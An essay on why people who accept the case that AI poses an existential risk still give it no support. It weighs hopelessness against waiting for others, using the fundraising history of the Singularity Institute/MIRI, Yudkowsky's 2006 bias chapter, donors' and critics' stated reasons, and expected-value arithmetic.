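# Why people who accept the case for reducing AI risk still do not support it: seeing no chance of success, and waiting for others to act

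## The two explanations and where they come from

Many people agree that advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity or come close to it, but far fewer give money, time or political backing to preventing this. Some of those who hold back think nothing can work, while others think something could work but leave it to someone else.

Two people may accept the same case for worrying about AI and give nothing for different reasons, though they look the same from outside. The first thinks nobody has a plan with any real chance of success, so a donation would be wasted. The second thinks some of the people working on the problem have a fair chance and deserve help, but she has never helped them. A better plan might persuade the first person to give without changing what the second does, since she already thought the existing work had a fair chance.

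### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines it slightly more widely, to cover the premature extinction of all "Earth-originating intelligent life". Under either definition, a catastrophe with survivors can qualify if it permanently closes off humanity's prospects.

Support means contributing money, work, time, public advocacy or political pressure to reduce the risk. Agreeing in conversation does not count, because it takes no effort. A sympathetic non-supporter accepts that the risk is real and serious but contributes nothing.

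A futility judgement is the belief that the chance of success, or of one's own contribution mattering, is zero or as good as zero. The definition includes "as good as zero" because hardly anyone who calls the problem hopeless would insist that the chance is exactly zero. Bystander inaction means failing to act because others who could act are present, even though one accepts both the problem and a worthwhile chance of success. The name comes from the bystander effect in social psychology. *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility* (Jarrett, 2016) describes this effect as any one person becoming less likely to help as the number of other possible helpers rises.

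### From hearing of a risk to acting on it

Between hearing that AI might cause a catastrophe and doing something about it, a person has to accept roughly six things:

1. The risk is real.
2. Something could reduce it.
3. This particular plan or organisation could reduce it.
4. My contribution would add something.
5. Contributing is my job, and not only other people's.
6. I should do it now.

The list helps identify which belief a non-supporter lacks. People don't work through it in order, and they can doubt several items at once, but one missing belief is enough to stop someone from contributing. Someone who rejects the claim that the risk is real is not a sympathetic non-supporter, so the puzzle concerns the other five beliefs.

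A judgement of futility can take three forms. The broadest is that nothing could reduce the risk, perhaps because the technology will arrive whatever anyone does. A narrower one is that something might work but this organisation's plan will not. The narrowest is that the plan may succeed, but one more donor or one more letter to a legislator would not affect the outcome. This last form is a doubt about the marginal effect, meaning the change in the probability of a good outcome that one extra contribution causes. Psychologists who study how people respond to warnings make a related distinction between response efficacy, the belief that a recommended action would reduce the threat, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out. For example, someone may be confident that technical safety research would help but equally confident that she could never do any.

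Bystanders who do not act may hold all of those beliefs, but they lack the belief that "it is my job" or that "I should do it now". Diffusion of responsibility, the weakening of each person's felt duty to act as the number of possible helpers grows, undermines the belief that the job is one's own. So does free riding, enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. A free rider may know exactly what he is doing, whereas someone who feels less responsible in a crowd need not have calculated anything.

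Pluralistic ignorance, in which people mistake one another's outward calm or silence for a lack of concern, is harder to place because its effect depends on whether someone already accepts the risk. Someone who is undecided may doubt that the risk is real because she thinks people would look worried if it were. If she already accepts the risk, pluralistic ignorance can only make it feel less urgent than she would have judged it alone.

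A thought experiment separates the two explanations fairly well. Suppose everyone else who might help announces that they will not. A person who was waiting for them now has a strong reason to act, while a person who thought the plan hopeless has, if anything, less reason than before. Now suppose instead that the other helpers stay and the plan turns out to have excellent odds. The second person no longer has grounds to think it futile, but the first can still wait for others to act. A conditional pledge, a promise to act that binds only if a stated number of others promise the same, addresses the waiting. It offers little to someone who thinks the plan would fail even with a thousand backers.

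Some cases are still ambiguous. Someone who says "Other people have this covered" might mean that their own contribution would add little, which is correct if the project already has all the money it can use. They might equally be handing the duty to someone else. A listener cannot tell which from the words alone, and the speaker may not know either.

### A small institute and its in-principle supporters

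The puzzle has a long history at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute used "singularity" to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, and at first it aimed to bring that about. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out the technologies, efforts and resources needed to reach it, and proposed founding an institution for the purpose. Over the next few years, the institute put more emphasis on the danger. By May 2004, its policy was not to start any AI project with a major potential for existential risk until it had proof that the result would be good for all of humanity.

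The institute was short of money from the beginning. In August 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that it could not yet legally solicit donations because it had not managed to register as a charity in Georgia (preserved in a mailing-list message by Lorrey, 2000). It also had no tax-exempt status yet. An October message by Atkins (2000) preserves part of an argument over fundraising, in which one list member disbelieved the pitch that "your dollars accomplish around a hundred times as much". This doubt about how much an extra donation would achieve appeared within months of the institute's founding.

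Two years later the main donors dropped out. *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (Yudkowsky, 2002) reproduces Brian Atkins's announcement that he and Sabine could no longer afford to fund the institute, though they still believed it deserved help. The earliest well-documented loss of support therefore fits neither explanation, since the couple accepted the whole argument and stopped giving because they had run out of money.

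They had been paying for a fellowship of $24,000 a year plus rent-free housing. Yudkowsky put the cost of replacing both at about $32,000. Another donor had covered four months. After that, Yudkowsky planned to live on savings and then take a job that would leave him some energy for the work, an outcome he said he would count as a failure. "There's a difference between knowing you have to try, and expecting to succeed," he wrote. That remark counts against the view of the first of the two people above, who considers a poor chance of success enough reason not to support the work.

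Yudkowsky also expected little from large private foundations because their fields of interest were too narrow, their funding cycles were too slow, and their committees were made up of people "afraid of looking foolish to each other". The last reason comes close to bystander inaction, though he was describing embarrassment rather than a hope that another foundation would pay. He thought individuals were the most likely source of funding.

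The institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, listed nine donors for March and April 2004 (Emerson 2004). Two gave $7,000 and $1,200, two made single gifts of $200 each, and five signed up for monthly payments totalling $280. The largest gift was about three quarters of the total. In the same issue, the institute sought major donors to match $10,000 in gifts towards what it called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky; one had so far come forward, with $2,000. It also thanked volunteers for their time and asked that "each in-principle supporter become a regular donor". An in-principle supporter who gives neither money nor time is a sympathetic non-supporter, and the appeal makes sense only if the institute believed it had a good number of them.

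It may have been right, but the donor list is weak evidence for it. Emerson gave no count of sympathisers, and the organisation may have had only nine donors because few people had heard of it. The institute did grow, and by early 2011 it was spending about $500,000 a year, according to interview notes from the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011). It had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Appeals to the wider readership could still go slowly, and a post from the end of that year is titled *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*.

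In the same interview, the GiveWell representative agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk but doubted that "the specific work you're doing" would help, adding that he knew little about AI. His doubt was about one organisation's plan.

### The 2006 chapter

The best early treatment of the puzzle is Yudkowsky's (2006) *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky reviews laboratory findings on systematic errors of judgement and considers how each error might distort thinking about extinction. Near the end he addresses a question people sometimes ask him: if a given existential risk is real, why aren't more people doing something about it?

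He offers ten possible answers before the one that interests him most. The table lists each answer with the mechanism he describes for it and the belief in the chain that it would most directly weaken. The pairing with beliefs is an interpretation, since his own list is unsorted.

| People may … | Mechanism | Belief it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| be overconfident and over-optimistic | Certainty runs ahead of accuracy | The risk is real |
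| fix on overly specific scenarios | Added detail makes a story feel likelier while making it less likely | The risk is real |
| remember no past extinction | People judge likelihood by how easily examples come to mind | The risk is real |
| overestimate how predictable the past was | Hindsight hides old surprises, so people expect few new ones | The risk is real |
| miss how hard it is to prepare without hindsight | Afterwards one warning sign stands out; beforehand there were many like it | I should do it now |
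| prefer philanthropic gambles with likelier payoffs | They neglect the size of the stakes | This plan could reduce it, or my contribution would add something |
| take good news about a technology's benefits as good news about its risks | One overall feeling governs both judgements | The risk is real |
| absorb films in which the world is saved | Fiction colours expectations even when people know it is fiction | The risk is real |
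| buy moral satisfaction more easily from other charities | They give until they feel they have done their part | Contributing is my job |
| look for arguments that humanity will survive | The alternative is too unpleasant | The risk is real |

Seven of the ten explain why people don't believe in the danger, so they are of little help in understanding those who do. This is because the people who asked the question were still unsure whether the risk was real.

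The preference for likelier payoffs is the nearest thing on the list to a futility judgement. Its strength depends on scope neglect, the tendency to ignore quantity when valuing things, which Yudkowsky discusses elsewhere in the chapter. In one study, Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much more tax they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups heard that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were at stake, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. If a hundredfold rise in what is at stake adds only ten per cent to what people will pay, then they choose between causes almost entirely by probability, and prefer a safe bet to a long shot however much more the long shot might save. A donor with this preference can still grant that the long shot has a real chance of success, which a donor who had judged it futile would deny.

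The moral-satisfaction answer comes from a hypothesis of Kahneman and Knetsch that he cites, in which people give enough to produce a "warm glow", and the amount needed depends on the giver rather than the problem. A person who has already given that much to another charity may accept every claim about AI and feel no remaining duty, whether or not anyone else is standing by.

The second explanation, waiting for others to act, draws on the bystander effect. Yudkowsky describes Latané and Darley's experiments, in which people were less likely to report smoke or help someone apparently having a seizure when others were present. He gives the usual explanation, diffusion of responsibility and pluralistic ignorance. He suggests that people who ask why nobody is reacting are themselves looking around for a reaction while trying to appear calm. If they want to know why others aren't reacting before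 they respond, he writes, they "may have just answered [their] own question".

He calls this idea only "one possible component". It also explains something slightly different from the inaction of the second person in the opening example. His questioner treats other people's inaction as evidence about whether the danger exists, whereas she has no doubt that it does. To explain her inaction, the idea has to rely on diffusion of responsibility, or on the way other people's calm makes a danger she already accepts feel less urgent.

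Yudkowsky says there was "not yet experimental literature specific to the psychology of existential risks", so his list consists of conjectures drawn from studies of smoke, birds and insurance. He also reports, as an anecdotal observation, that some otherwise gentle people respond to talk of extinction by suggesting that humanity may not deserve to survive. If they mean it, they lack the desire to avoid catastrophe that the six-step chain assumes.

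### Who first paired the two explanations

It is unclear who first divided people into those who see no hope and those who wait for others. The two explanations appear separately in the institute's early circle, alongside others that fit neither. In a mailing-list reply from 2002 or earlier, Yudkowsky blamed reasoning ability when a correspondent asked why apparently intelligent people were not convinced that the Singularity was a good bet. He answered that being "rationally intelligent" is much harder than being "relatively intelligent". In October 2004, an institute appeal headed "Donate Today and Tomorrow" set off a discussion on SL4, a mailing list where its followers gathered. In that discussion, Medina (2004) addressed whether Yudkowsky could get a university post or a student stipend without already having a doctorate. The 2006 chapter gives the bystander explanation in full, but its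 remark about likelier payoffs is only related to the futility explanation.

Later work took up the bystander explanation on its own. *Collective Apathy and the Internet* applies the same two mechanisms to problems that people come across online. In *On bystander effects regarding AI risk*, Schubert (2022) notes that people have cited the bystander effect as a reason for underinvestment in reducing AI risk, and asks how far the worry is justified.

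### A warning about this kind of explanation

Yudkowsky closes the chapter with a caution that applies to everything written on this subject, including his own bystander suggestion. He says that any true but uncomfortable idea will seem to fit the pattern of at least one psychological error, so someone who knows a little psychology can dismiss an opponent without learning anything about the issue. His rule is to address the opponent's factual mistakes first: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?"

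Earlier in the chapter he supports the warning with a study by Taber and Lodge, who exposed students to arguments about gun control and affirmative action. They found that politically knowledgeable students were more prone to bias, because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked. Learning about biases also gives people more to use against such arguments, so those who look for errors only in the other side's reasoning become harder to correct with each error they learn to spot.

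Campaigners can too easily blame a bystander effect when people do not give, which spares them from asking whether their plan is any good. The GiveWell interviewer who doubted the institute's work, for example, had made a claim about that work, and the proper reply was evidence that the work would help. Non-supporters can likewise dismiss campaigners as people who enjoy apocalyptic stories. Yudkowsky answers that calling a scenario extreme or dystopian is literary criticism, which cannot be used to calculate the probability of an asteroid strike.

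## What sympathetic readers gave as their reasons

Between 2010 and 2012, some people who took the danger from AI seriously explained in writing why they gave the Singularity Institute nothing, or less than they could. Most of them wrote on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. Because they chose to comment, their reasons don't show how common any reason was among people who stayed silent. Their accounts can still be used to test the two explanations, and in most of these cases neither fits well.

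### Karnofsky's objection and the institute's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, left the fullest record of his reasons. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short GiveWell blog post, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor.

One reader asked Karnofsky in the comments whether even a fairly small reduction in existential risk would do more good than anything a charity could do for people alive today. He agreed with the literal claim but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that donors should fund existential-risk charities. He had discussed many proposals, and none had convinced him that it would do more for humanity's survival than ordinary good works. It also bothered him that the arguments would sound equally good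 whatever the facts about the world, the proposals or the staff.

This looks like an unusual kind of futility judgement, because long odds alone did not put Karnofsky off. He said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figure, but he had no basis for any such figure for the institute. He compared giving on those terms to Pascal's mugging, in which someone acts on a story with no evidence behind it because the imagined stakes are huge. Neither someone who puts the chance at zero nor someone who refuses to pay until he can estimate it will give, but evidence should sway the second person much more easily.

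Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. The published notes label his lines "GiveWell" and those of Jasen Murray and others at the institute "SIAI". Karnofsky agreed with "many of your most controversial views", and the staff told him they had no immediate plans for more funding.

Karnofsky's main doubt in that conversation was about the team. He wanted to see patents, commercially viable products, or publications outside philosophy. The staff answered that releasing general knowledge about building AI could work against their mission, and that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for instance, had been creating a programming language called Flare and dropped it when he decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky said he understood, but as an outsider he was "holding back and waiting" for achievements of that kind.

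Karnofsky treated other people's behaviour as evidence about the institute's quality. Although that phrase might suggest bystander inaction, he never said that the duty to act belonged to others. It mattered to him that people who ought to know better mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and he thought a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become a donor, might change his mind. When they spoke that year (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011), Tallinn proposed developing tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it strayed from expected behaviour. He admitted that nobody knew how long it would be before anyone might need them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

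Karnofsky published a longer critique in 2012, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He argued that even an AI designed to pursue a "Friendly" goal would be extraordinarily dangerous, so the institute's theoretical work could reduce the risk only to a limited degree. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" AI, which works out plans for people to consider, and an "agent" AI, which itself acts in the world. He also found the institute's arguments too vague to rebut.

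In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, accepted many of the objections about its past competence. He also agreed that its arguments were often vague, which he attributed to the work involved in writing up hundreds of them. He answered the first objection by saying that the institute had only ever claimed to offer a chance, and that not trying would almost certainly produce an unfriendly AI. He thought reforming the institute would be easier than starting again because it already had donors, attention and experience. If somebody launched a more effective organisation that was just as flexible, he wrote, the institute should probably close and try to move its supporters there.

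Two years later, Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed whether an informed sympathiser could reasonably decline to give. Muehlhauser listed the quick tests that a busy outsider would apply to the institute: whether accomplished academics agree with it, whether its researchers have normal credentials, and whether it submits its work to peer review. He thought it mostly failed them, and that non-experts therefore had little reason to believe it. Karnofsky thought that even someone who had read everything the institute had put out and talked at length with its staff could rationally remain unconvinced if they lacked a technical background. He compared such a person to a dentist who knows nothing about Africa and wants to spend a week on whatever would help Africa most. Karnofsky would probably tell the dentist to spend the week on dentistry.

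### John Baez and the people who "continue to ignore" the arguments

The mathematician John Baez interviewed Yudkowsky for his online column, *This Week's Finds*. In the last instalment, Yudkowsky argued that even a tiny probability of preventing the extinction of intelligent life outweighs a large probability of saving more species, and Baez answered "Ably argued!" A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* remarked that Baez had then presumably returned to his daily pursuits.

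Baez joined the discussion to say that he had already quit his daily pursuits, n-category theory and quantum gravity, and was interviewing people to help work out what to do instead, so he is not a perfect example of a sympathetic non-supporter. Talking to Yudkowsky had helped him decide against environmentalism "in the customary sense" and in favour of something new that used his mathematics. He also explained why he might still not choose AI. He might take a high chance of doing a little good over a tiny chance of doing enormous good, where others would not, and he thought neither choice was necessarily irrational. Yudkowsky's 2006 list includes this preference for likelier payoffs.

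Baez admitted in an April 2011 blog post, excerpted in the LessWrong post *What To Do*, that he would be happy to let everyone else deal with the world's problems. But the more he studied those problems, the less tenable this seemed, "especially since so many people are doing just that".

The LessWrong commenter XiXiDu then reported that most of the well-known people he had asked about AI risk and the best charity to fund took the same stance as Baez: "they accept the arguments but continue to ignore them". His report would be strong evidence of this pattern if others could check it, but only a few of his correspondents let him publish their answers.

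The one answer he printed, from the novelist Greg Egan, does not fit his summary, because Egan had not accepted the argument. Asked what he would do with $100,000 to give to charity, Egan said he would spend a week or two looking for a promising project in tropical medicine and, failing that, would give the money to Médecins Sans Frontières. He did not believe AI posed an existential threat. He thought AI research would bring some benefits in the long run, but that $100,000 would have a negligible effect on them. Baez had not ignored the argument. The unpublished replies may have fitted the summary better. XiXiDu's charity question was also a poor way to find out, since people can name a medical charity simply because they trust it to spend the money well.

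### Two threads and a slow fundraiser

The 2010 LessWrong post *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* came from someone who could follow much of the institute's reasoning but could not tell whether to believe it. He wrote that the probability estimates depended on one another and that he could see no data supporting them. Nobody outside the institute had reviewed the work. He also asked why prominent people who knew the subject, such as AI researcher Marvin Minsky, were not visibly alarmed. Yudkowsky replied that a person should include such difficulties in a probability estimate and act on it, and that the questioner hadn't read enough to judge. He added that scientists gain no prestige from reviewing very long arguments by outsiders.

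One of the institute's donors also answered, and his answer does not fit the futility explanation well. He had covered more than 3 per cent of the institute's operating costs that year, yet he thought it very likely to fail "in their mission in every way". He gave because he had looked at the alternatives and found none nearly as good. Karnofsky also doubted that the institute would succeed, but he treated that doubt as a reason not to donate.

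In *What are YOU doing against risks from AI?*, another poster asked people who agreed with the institute why they weren't doing more. Several respondents were already giving, so the thread is partly about people who gave less than they might have. Their replies included:

- laziness, and a form of depression that shows itself as apathy
- akrasia, which means failing to do what one judges best
- lack of time, and not knowing what to do
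- a plan to earn money first and give later
- a preference for gathering information before committing
- the view that other problems offered larger expected payoffs

None of these readers wrote that other people were taking care of the problem. The closest was one who stayed cautious because the idea was so important and yet so few people were interested in it. He took their lack of interest as a sign that the danger might not be real, and he called his own reasoning a fallacy.

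The readers' failure to mention the bystander explanation is weak evidence against it. People may not notice that they have left a job to others, and this forum was a bad place to admit it. According to the original poster, comments announcing a donation to the institute got 50 or more upvotes. Confessing to laziness in front of that audience carries little risk, because the cause still looks worthy.

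Laziness is also a weak explanation. The respondent who blamed laziness and depression noted the irony that others on the forum were citing him as an example of somebody who did a lot. If people who give and people who don't both call themselves lazy, laziness can't be the only difference between them.

The institute's 2011 year-end fundraiser had raised about $20,000 of its $100,000 target when a LessWrong post drew attention to it. The institute's gross receipts in 2009 had been $631,794. Readers who responded to the post raised practical problems, so the shortfall is not a reliable count of people who had lost hope or were waiting for others. A fairly regular donor had not heard about the fundraiser until then. A reader in Ireland could not deduct the gift from his taxes. Another pointed out that the first item on the list of what the money would support was the institute's annual conference,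 which already broke even, so an extra dollar would make no difference to it.

### A donor who held back for more than a decade

Michael Dickens published an account of his giving in November 2024. For more than ten years he had cared about the long-term future and worried about existential risk, but had never donated directly to reducing it. He gave to animal-focused groups and to research on which causes matter most. He described funding this research as paying other people to think about priorities so that he didn't have to.

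The reasons he gave were mostly emotional. Animal suffering today seemed so vast to him that working on anything else felt irresponsible. He distrusted the judgement of people who worked on existential risk and disregarded animals, and he disliked hearing them talk about human extinction as if no other creatures counted. He said he started giving mostly because he noticed that distaste was driving his choices, and only a little because of new arguments. He still didn't expect technical research to make AI safe in time, so he chose to support political advocacy for slowing AI down, which he thought might work.

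### Reasons that fit neither explanation

The table sorts the reasons by which of the six beliefs set out earlier each one most directly weakens. The sorting is an interpretation, and some reasons could fit under two beliefs.

| Stated reason | Belief it weakens | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The argument for the danger is unproven | The risk is real | Neither |
| Few others seem interested | The risk is real | Neither, though it resembles pluralistic ignorance |
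| No proposal clearly helps, and the team is unproven | This plan could reduce it | Futility, about one plan |
| The organisation may mishandle money | This plan could reduce it | Neither |
| The organisation can't use more money | My contribution would add something | Futility in form, without the hopelessness |
| Other causes are more urgent or pay off more surely | Contributing is my job | Neither |
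| I will give when I earn more or know more | I should do it now | Neither |
| I dislike the cause or its supporters | None | Neither |
| I am lazy, depressed or short of time | None | Neither |

In the last two rows, a person may hold all six beliefs and still do nothing, so the chain of beliefs does not fully explain what it takes to act. Dickens accepted the argument and had money to give, but he did not want to give it to these people.

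Distrust of an organisation is easy to confuse with a belief that its work is futile, because both lead a donor to say that the money would be wasted. A commenter under *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* told a friend who was studying accounting about a theft from the institute. The friend asked whether an outside accountant audited its statements. They searched and found no sign of an audit, and the friend said he would never donate to an organisation without one. He didn't say whether he thought the research could succeed, and an audit would have met his objection.

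An organisation may also not need more money. The Singularity Institute gave donors reason to think this in the 2011 interview. In January 2012, Karnofsky wrote that its representatives had since implied they could use more funding but had shown no interest in explaining this to him in detail. Dickens, writing about the much larger field of 2024, basically agreed with another donor that few existential-risk organisations were fundamentally short of money, but he believed that some of the most promising ones were. A donor who thinks an organisation is fully funded has made a futility judgement, because he thinks his own gift would be useless. He may still think the organisation is doing very well and be glad to help it in some other way.

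Competing causes come up repeatedly. One commenter on Karnofsky's 2010 post favoured charities for people alive today because their benefits are actual while "risks are only 'risks'". Politicians apparently react similarly. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024) reports on 53 interviews from a study of lawyers and other advocates who work on existential risk. One advocate said that lawmakers often ask how they can think about the subject with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". This account is secondhand, but it describes busy people ranking their problems, who need not believe that nothing can work or that somebody else will handle it.

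People also cited embarrassment. A commenter under *What To Do* thought that working on runaway AI made a person a "weirdo" and was slightly more embarrassing than wearing a tinfoil hat, whereas working on the environment was perfectly normal in some fairly large social circles. Someone who keeps quiet out of embarrassment may be certain of the danger and know exactly what they could do about it.

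### Whether to believe the stated reasons

People sometimes decide first and find a reason afterwards. Hopelessness would make a good excuse, since it lets someone accept the whole case for reducing AI risk without being obliged to act on it.

In *What To Do*, XiXiDu suggested that Baez and others who understood the arguments but still worked on other things were rationalising. He said that he had instead tried to prove to himself that the idea of runaway self-improvement was flawed. He felt that accepting the argument in full would oblige him to give up everything that did not contribute to the research or earn money for it, and he found that unbearable. A person in this position has a strong motive to conclude that the argument is wrong or the plan hopeless, and could sincerely give either as his reason.

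It is easy to accuse people of rationalising, though, and another commenter warned him against it because people may simply estimate the probabilities differently. Someone else pointed out that charities for the world's poor raise the same worry about unlimited demands. Most people who take those charities seriously settle on some balance between giving and the rest of their lives. If so, the fear of having to give up everything cannot by itself explain why someone supports those charities but not efforts to reduce AI risk.

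Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these discussions, took the suspicion further in *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*. He noticed that critics of the institute's plan to build a friendly AI disagreed widely about what to do instead, with some preferring computer security, some better laws, some mind uploading, and some wanting to stop worrying altogether. Ideal reasoners are not supposed to disagree, he wrote, so most of these proposals probably had causes that were less than rational. He included his own, because he had noticed that he was most optimistic about the technologies he knew least about. The same worry applies to anyone who rejects one plan and names a better one, although Dai was writing about critics' rival plans rather than donors' excuses.

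A commenter replied that such disagreement proves very little, because critics could be very good at spotting a bad plan and still recommend different alternatives. Suppose there are 10,000 possible lines of research and only one is right. Three critics each draw up a shortlist of ten, made up of the right one and nine others picked at random. Together the shortlists cover at most 28 lines, so a wrong plan chosen at random has less than a 0.3 per cent chance of being on any of them, and the critics will almost always agree in rejecting it. But if each critic then picks a favourite at random from their own shortlist, all three will choose the right one only once in a thousand times. Dai answered that he had meant only to point out that human judgement on the question seemed too noisy to use, not to vindicate the institute.

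People's actions after their stated obstacle is gone are better evidence of sincerity, and Karnofsky (2016) gives an example in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He had guessed that the experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned but weren't bothering to explain them. After getting to know AI researchers and watching how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he concluded that he was wrong. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that the subject would become a major priority for the Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-making organisation where he then worked. If his earlier doubts had been an excuse, he could easily have found new ones. But unlike most sympathisers, he had a professional duty to keep looking into the question, so his case is a poor guide to how often other people's doubts are sincere.

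Dickens's case, by contrast, suggests that people can sincerely believe the effort is futile and still be held back mainly by something else. For about a decade he had weakly believed that researchers were not on course to make AI safe in time, and for most of that period he was even more pessimistic about policy. Either belief would have been a respectable reason for giving nothing. He remained pessimistic about research but became more hopeful about policy, and he still attributed his long delay mainly to distaste. If asked a few years earlier, he might have given futility as his reason.

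## Judging that nothing can work: the arithmetic and the dispute

Dickens was pessimistic about research but still thought political advocacy worth funding. Despair about the technology and despair about the race to build it are separate beliefs, so the three forms of futility judgement described earlier become four:

- Nobody can solve the technical problem.
- Nobody can stop the race to build more powerful AI.
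- This organisation cannot help.
- My share is too small to matter.

Evidence against one of them often leaves the others untouched, so a reply has to start with which one the person believes.

Hardly anyone defends the full claim that nothing can solve the technical problem. Researchers call this problem alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want, even once the systems are more capable than people. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster, that none of the difficulties would be impossible "if we had 100 years to solve it using unlimited retries". He thinks people are not on course to solve them in practice, when they have only one critical try. This is a forecast about time and effort, and it leaves open whether more of either would help.

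In 2022 Yudkowsky also despaired of stopping the race. He wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. But a person can despair of solving alignment without despairing of stopping the race. By 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute is now called, had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, according to Harlan (2024) in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*. It responded by making public communication and policy change its top priority. Anyone who believes only one of the two claims still has something to fund, so general despair requires believing both.

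Doubts about a particular organisation are narrower than the judgement that nothing can work. A sceptic in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Nick Szabo* argued that a gift to an organisation matters only if that organisation succeeds where everyone else would have failed. He compared this to a basket in which all the good-looking eggs are rotten and one rotten-looking egg is fresh. A defender answered that the Singularity Institute was the only group paying attention to the problem, and the sceptic replied that this ought to make people more doubtful of the whole enterprise.

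Supporters could underestimate how much they were assuming. One talk from those years multiplied four guesses: an 80 per cent chance that somebody eventually builds AI, an 80 per cent chance that it kills us without safeguards, a 40 per cent chance that we manage the safeguards, and a 30 per cent chance that current work is the reason we manage them. The product is a little under 8 per cent. But it measures the good the institute does only if the last guess means a 30 per cent chance that humanity survives because of the institute and would have died without it, which is a much stronger claim than that the institute's work would play some part.

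### What a small share is worth

Almost everyone's share of a large effort is tiny. Whether it is too small to matter depends on what it is a share of:

value of a contribution = marginal effect × stakes − cost

The marginal effect is the change in the probability of a good outcome, and the stakes are the value of that outcome. The cost is what the same money or time would have achieved elsewhere, measured in the same units as the stakes.

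As an example with invented numbers, suppose $100 million lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, and that smaller sums have proportional effects. A $1,000 gift is one hundred-thousandth of the total, so it lowers the risk by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8 lives saved in expectation. Suppose also that the donor's next-best charity saves a life for every $5,000. By not giving her $1,000 there, she gives up saving 0.2 of a life.

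| What the $1,000 does to the risk | Expected lives | Minus the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by one in a billion | 8 | 7.8 |
| Lowers it by a tenth of that | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Nothing at all | 0 | −0.2 |
| 60% chance of lowering it by one in a billion, 40% chance of raising it by as much | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| The same, but 50% and 50% | 0 | −0.2 |
| The same, but 40% and 60% | −1.6 | −1.8 |

The donor can overestimate the size of the effect by a factor of ten and still do more good than with her other charity, and she breaks even at a factor of forty. She has much less room to be wrong about the direction, because lowering her confidence that the gift helps from 60 per cent to 50 per cent reduces the expected benefit to zero.

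The arithmetic also assumes that a gift's effect is proportional to its size. Donations often have no effect until they reach a certain total. A hundred gifts of $1,000, for example, might achieve nothing until the last one makes it possible to hire a researcher. A donor who doesn't know where her gift will fall in the sequence has a one in a hundred chance of completing the sum, so its average effect is the same as if effects were proportional. Diminishing returns are a bigger problem, because an organisation may have spent its first $100 million on its best ideas, and the next $1,000 would then achieve less than the average.

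Real estimates can be much lower than the invented one. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill suggested a lower bound of one in 100,000 for the chance that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. Thorstad (2025) quotes the figure in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* while criticising arguments like theirs. At that figure, each dollar is a hundred times less effective than in the example, so $1,000 saves 0.08 of a life in expectation, less than the 0.2 from the other charity. On that lower bound, a donor who counts only people now alive should give elsewhere, and she can decide this without thinking the work is hopeless. Greaves and MacAskill reach a different conclusion because they also count future generations.

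### Whether the chance is ever zero

A person who puts the marginal effect at exactly zero can skip this arithmetic, since zero times any stakes is zero, but people are bad at judging when that much confidence is justified. In one experiment that Yudkowsky reviews in his 2006 chapter, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time. At 10,000 to 1 they were right 87 per cent of the time, and at a million to one or more they were right 90 per cent, which would have justified odds of only 9 to 1.

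Alpert and Raiffa found something similar when people estimated quantities. They asked for ranges that people were 98 per cent sure contained the true value, and 426 of 1,000 true values fell outside. When they asked another group for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" limits, 38 per cent of the true values still fell outside. In a further group, feedback and a long explanation of the problem reduced the failures from 34 per cent to 19 per cent, still far above the 2 per cent expected from people who are correctly 98 per cent sure.

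The experiments suggest that feeling certain is poor evidence for odds of a million to one. Yudkowsky's rough conversion is that when an expert says "a million to one" without hard data or a precise, well-tested model, the proper odds are more like twenty to one. The experiments don't show that a plan has a 10 per cent chance of working whenever someone calls it hopeless. Their questions about causes of death had two options, so a person who knew nothing would get about half of them right. A plan for making AI safe has many ways to fail and perhaps only a few ways to succeed, so a critic who dismissed every such plan might have an excellent record.

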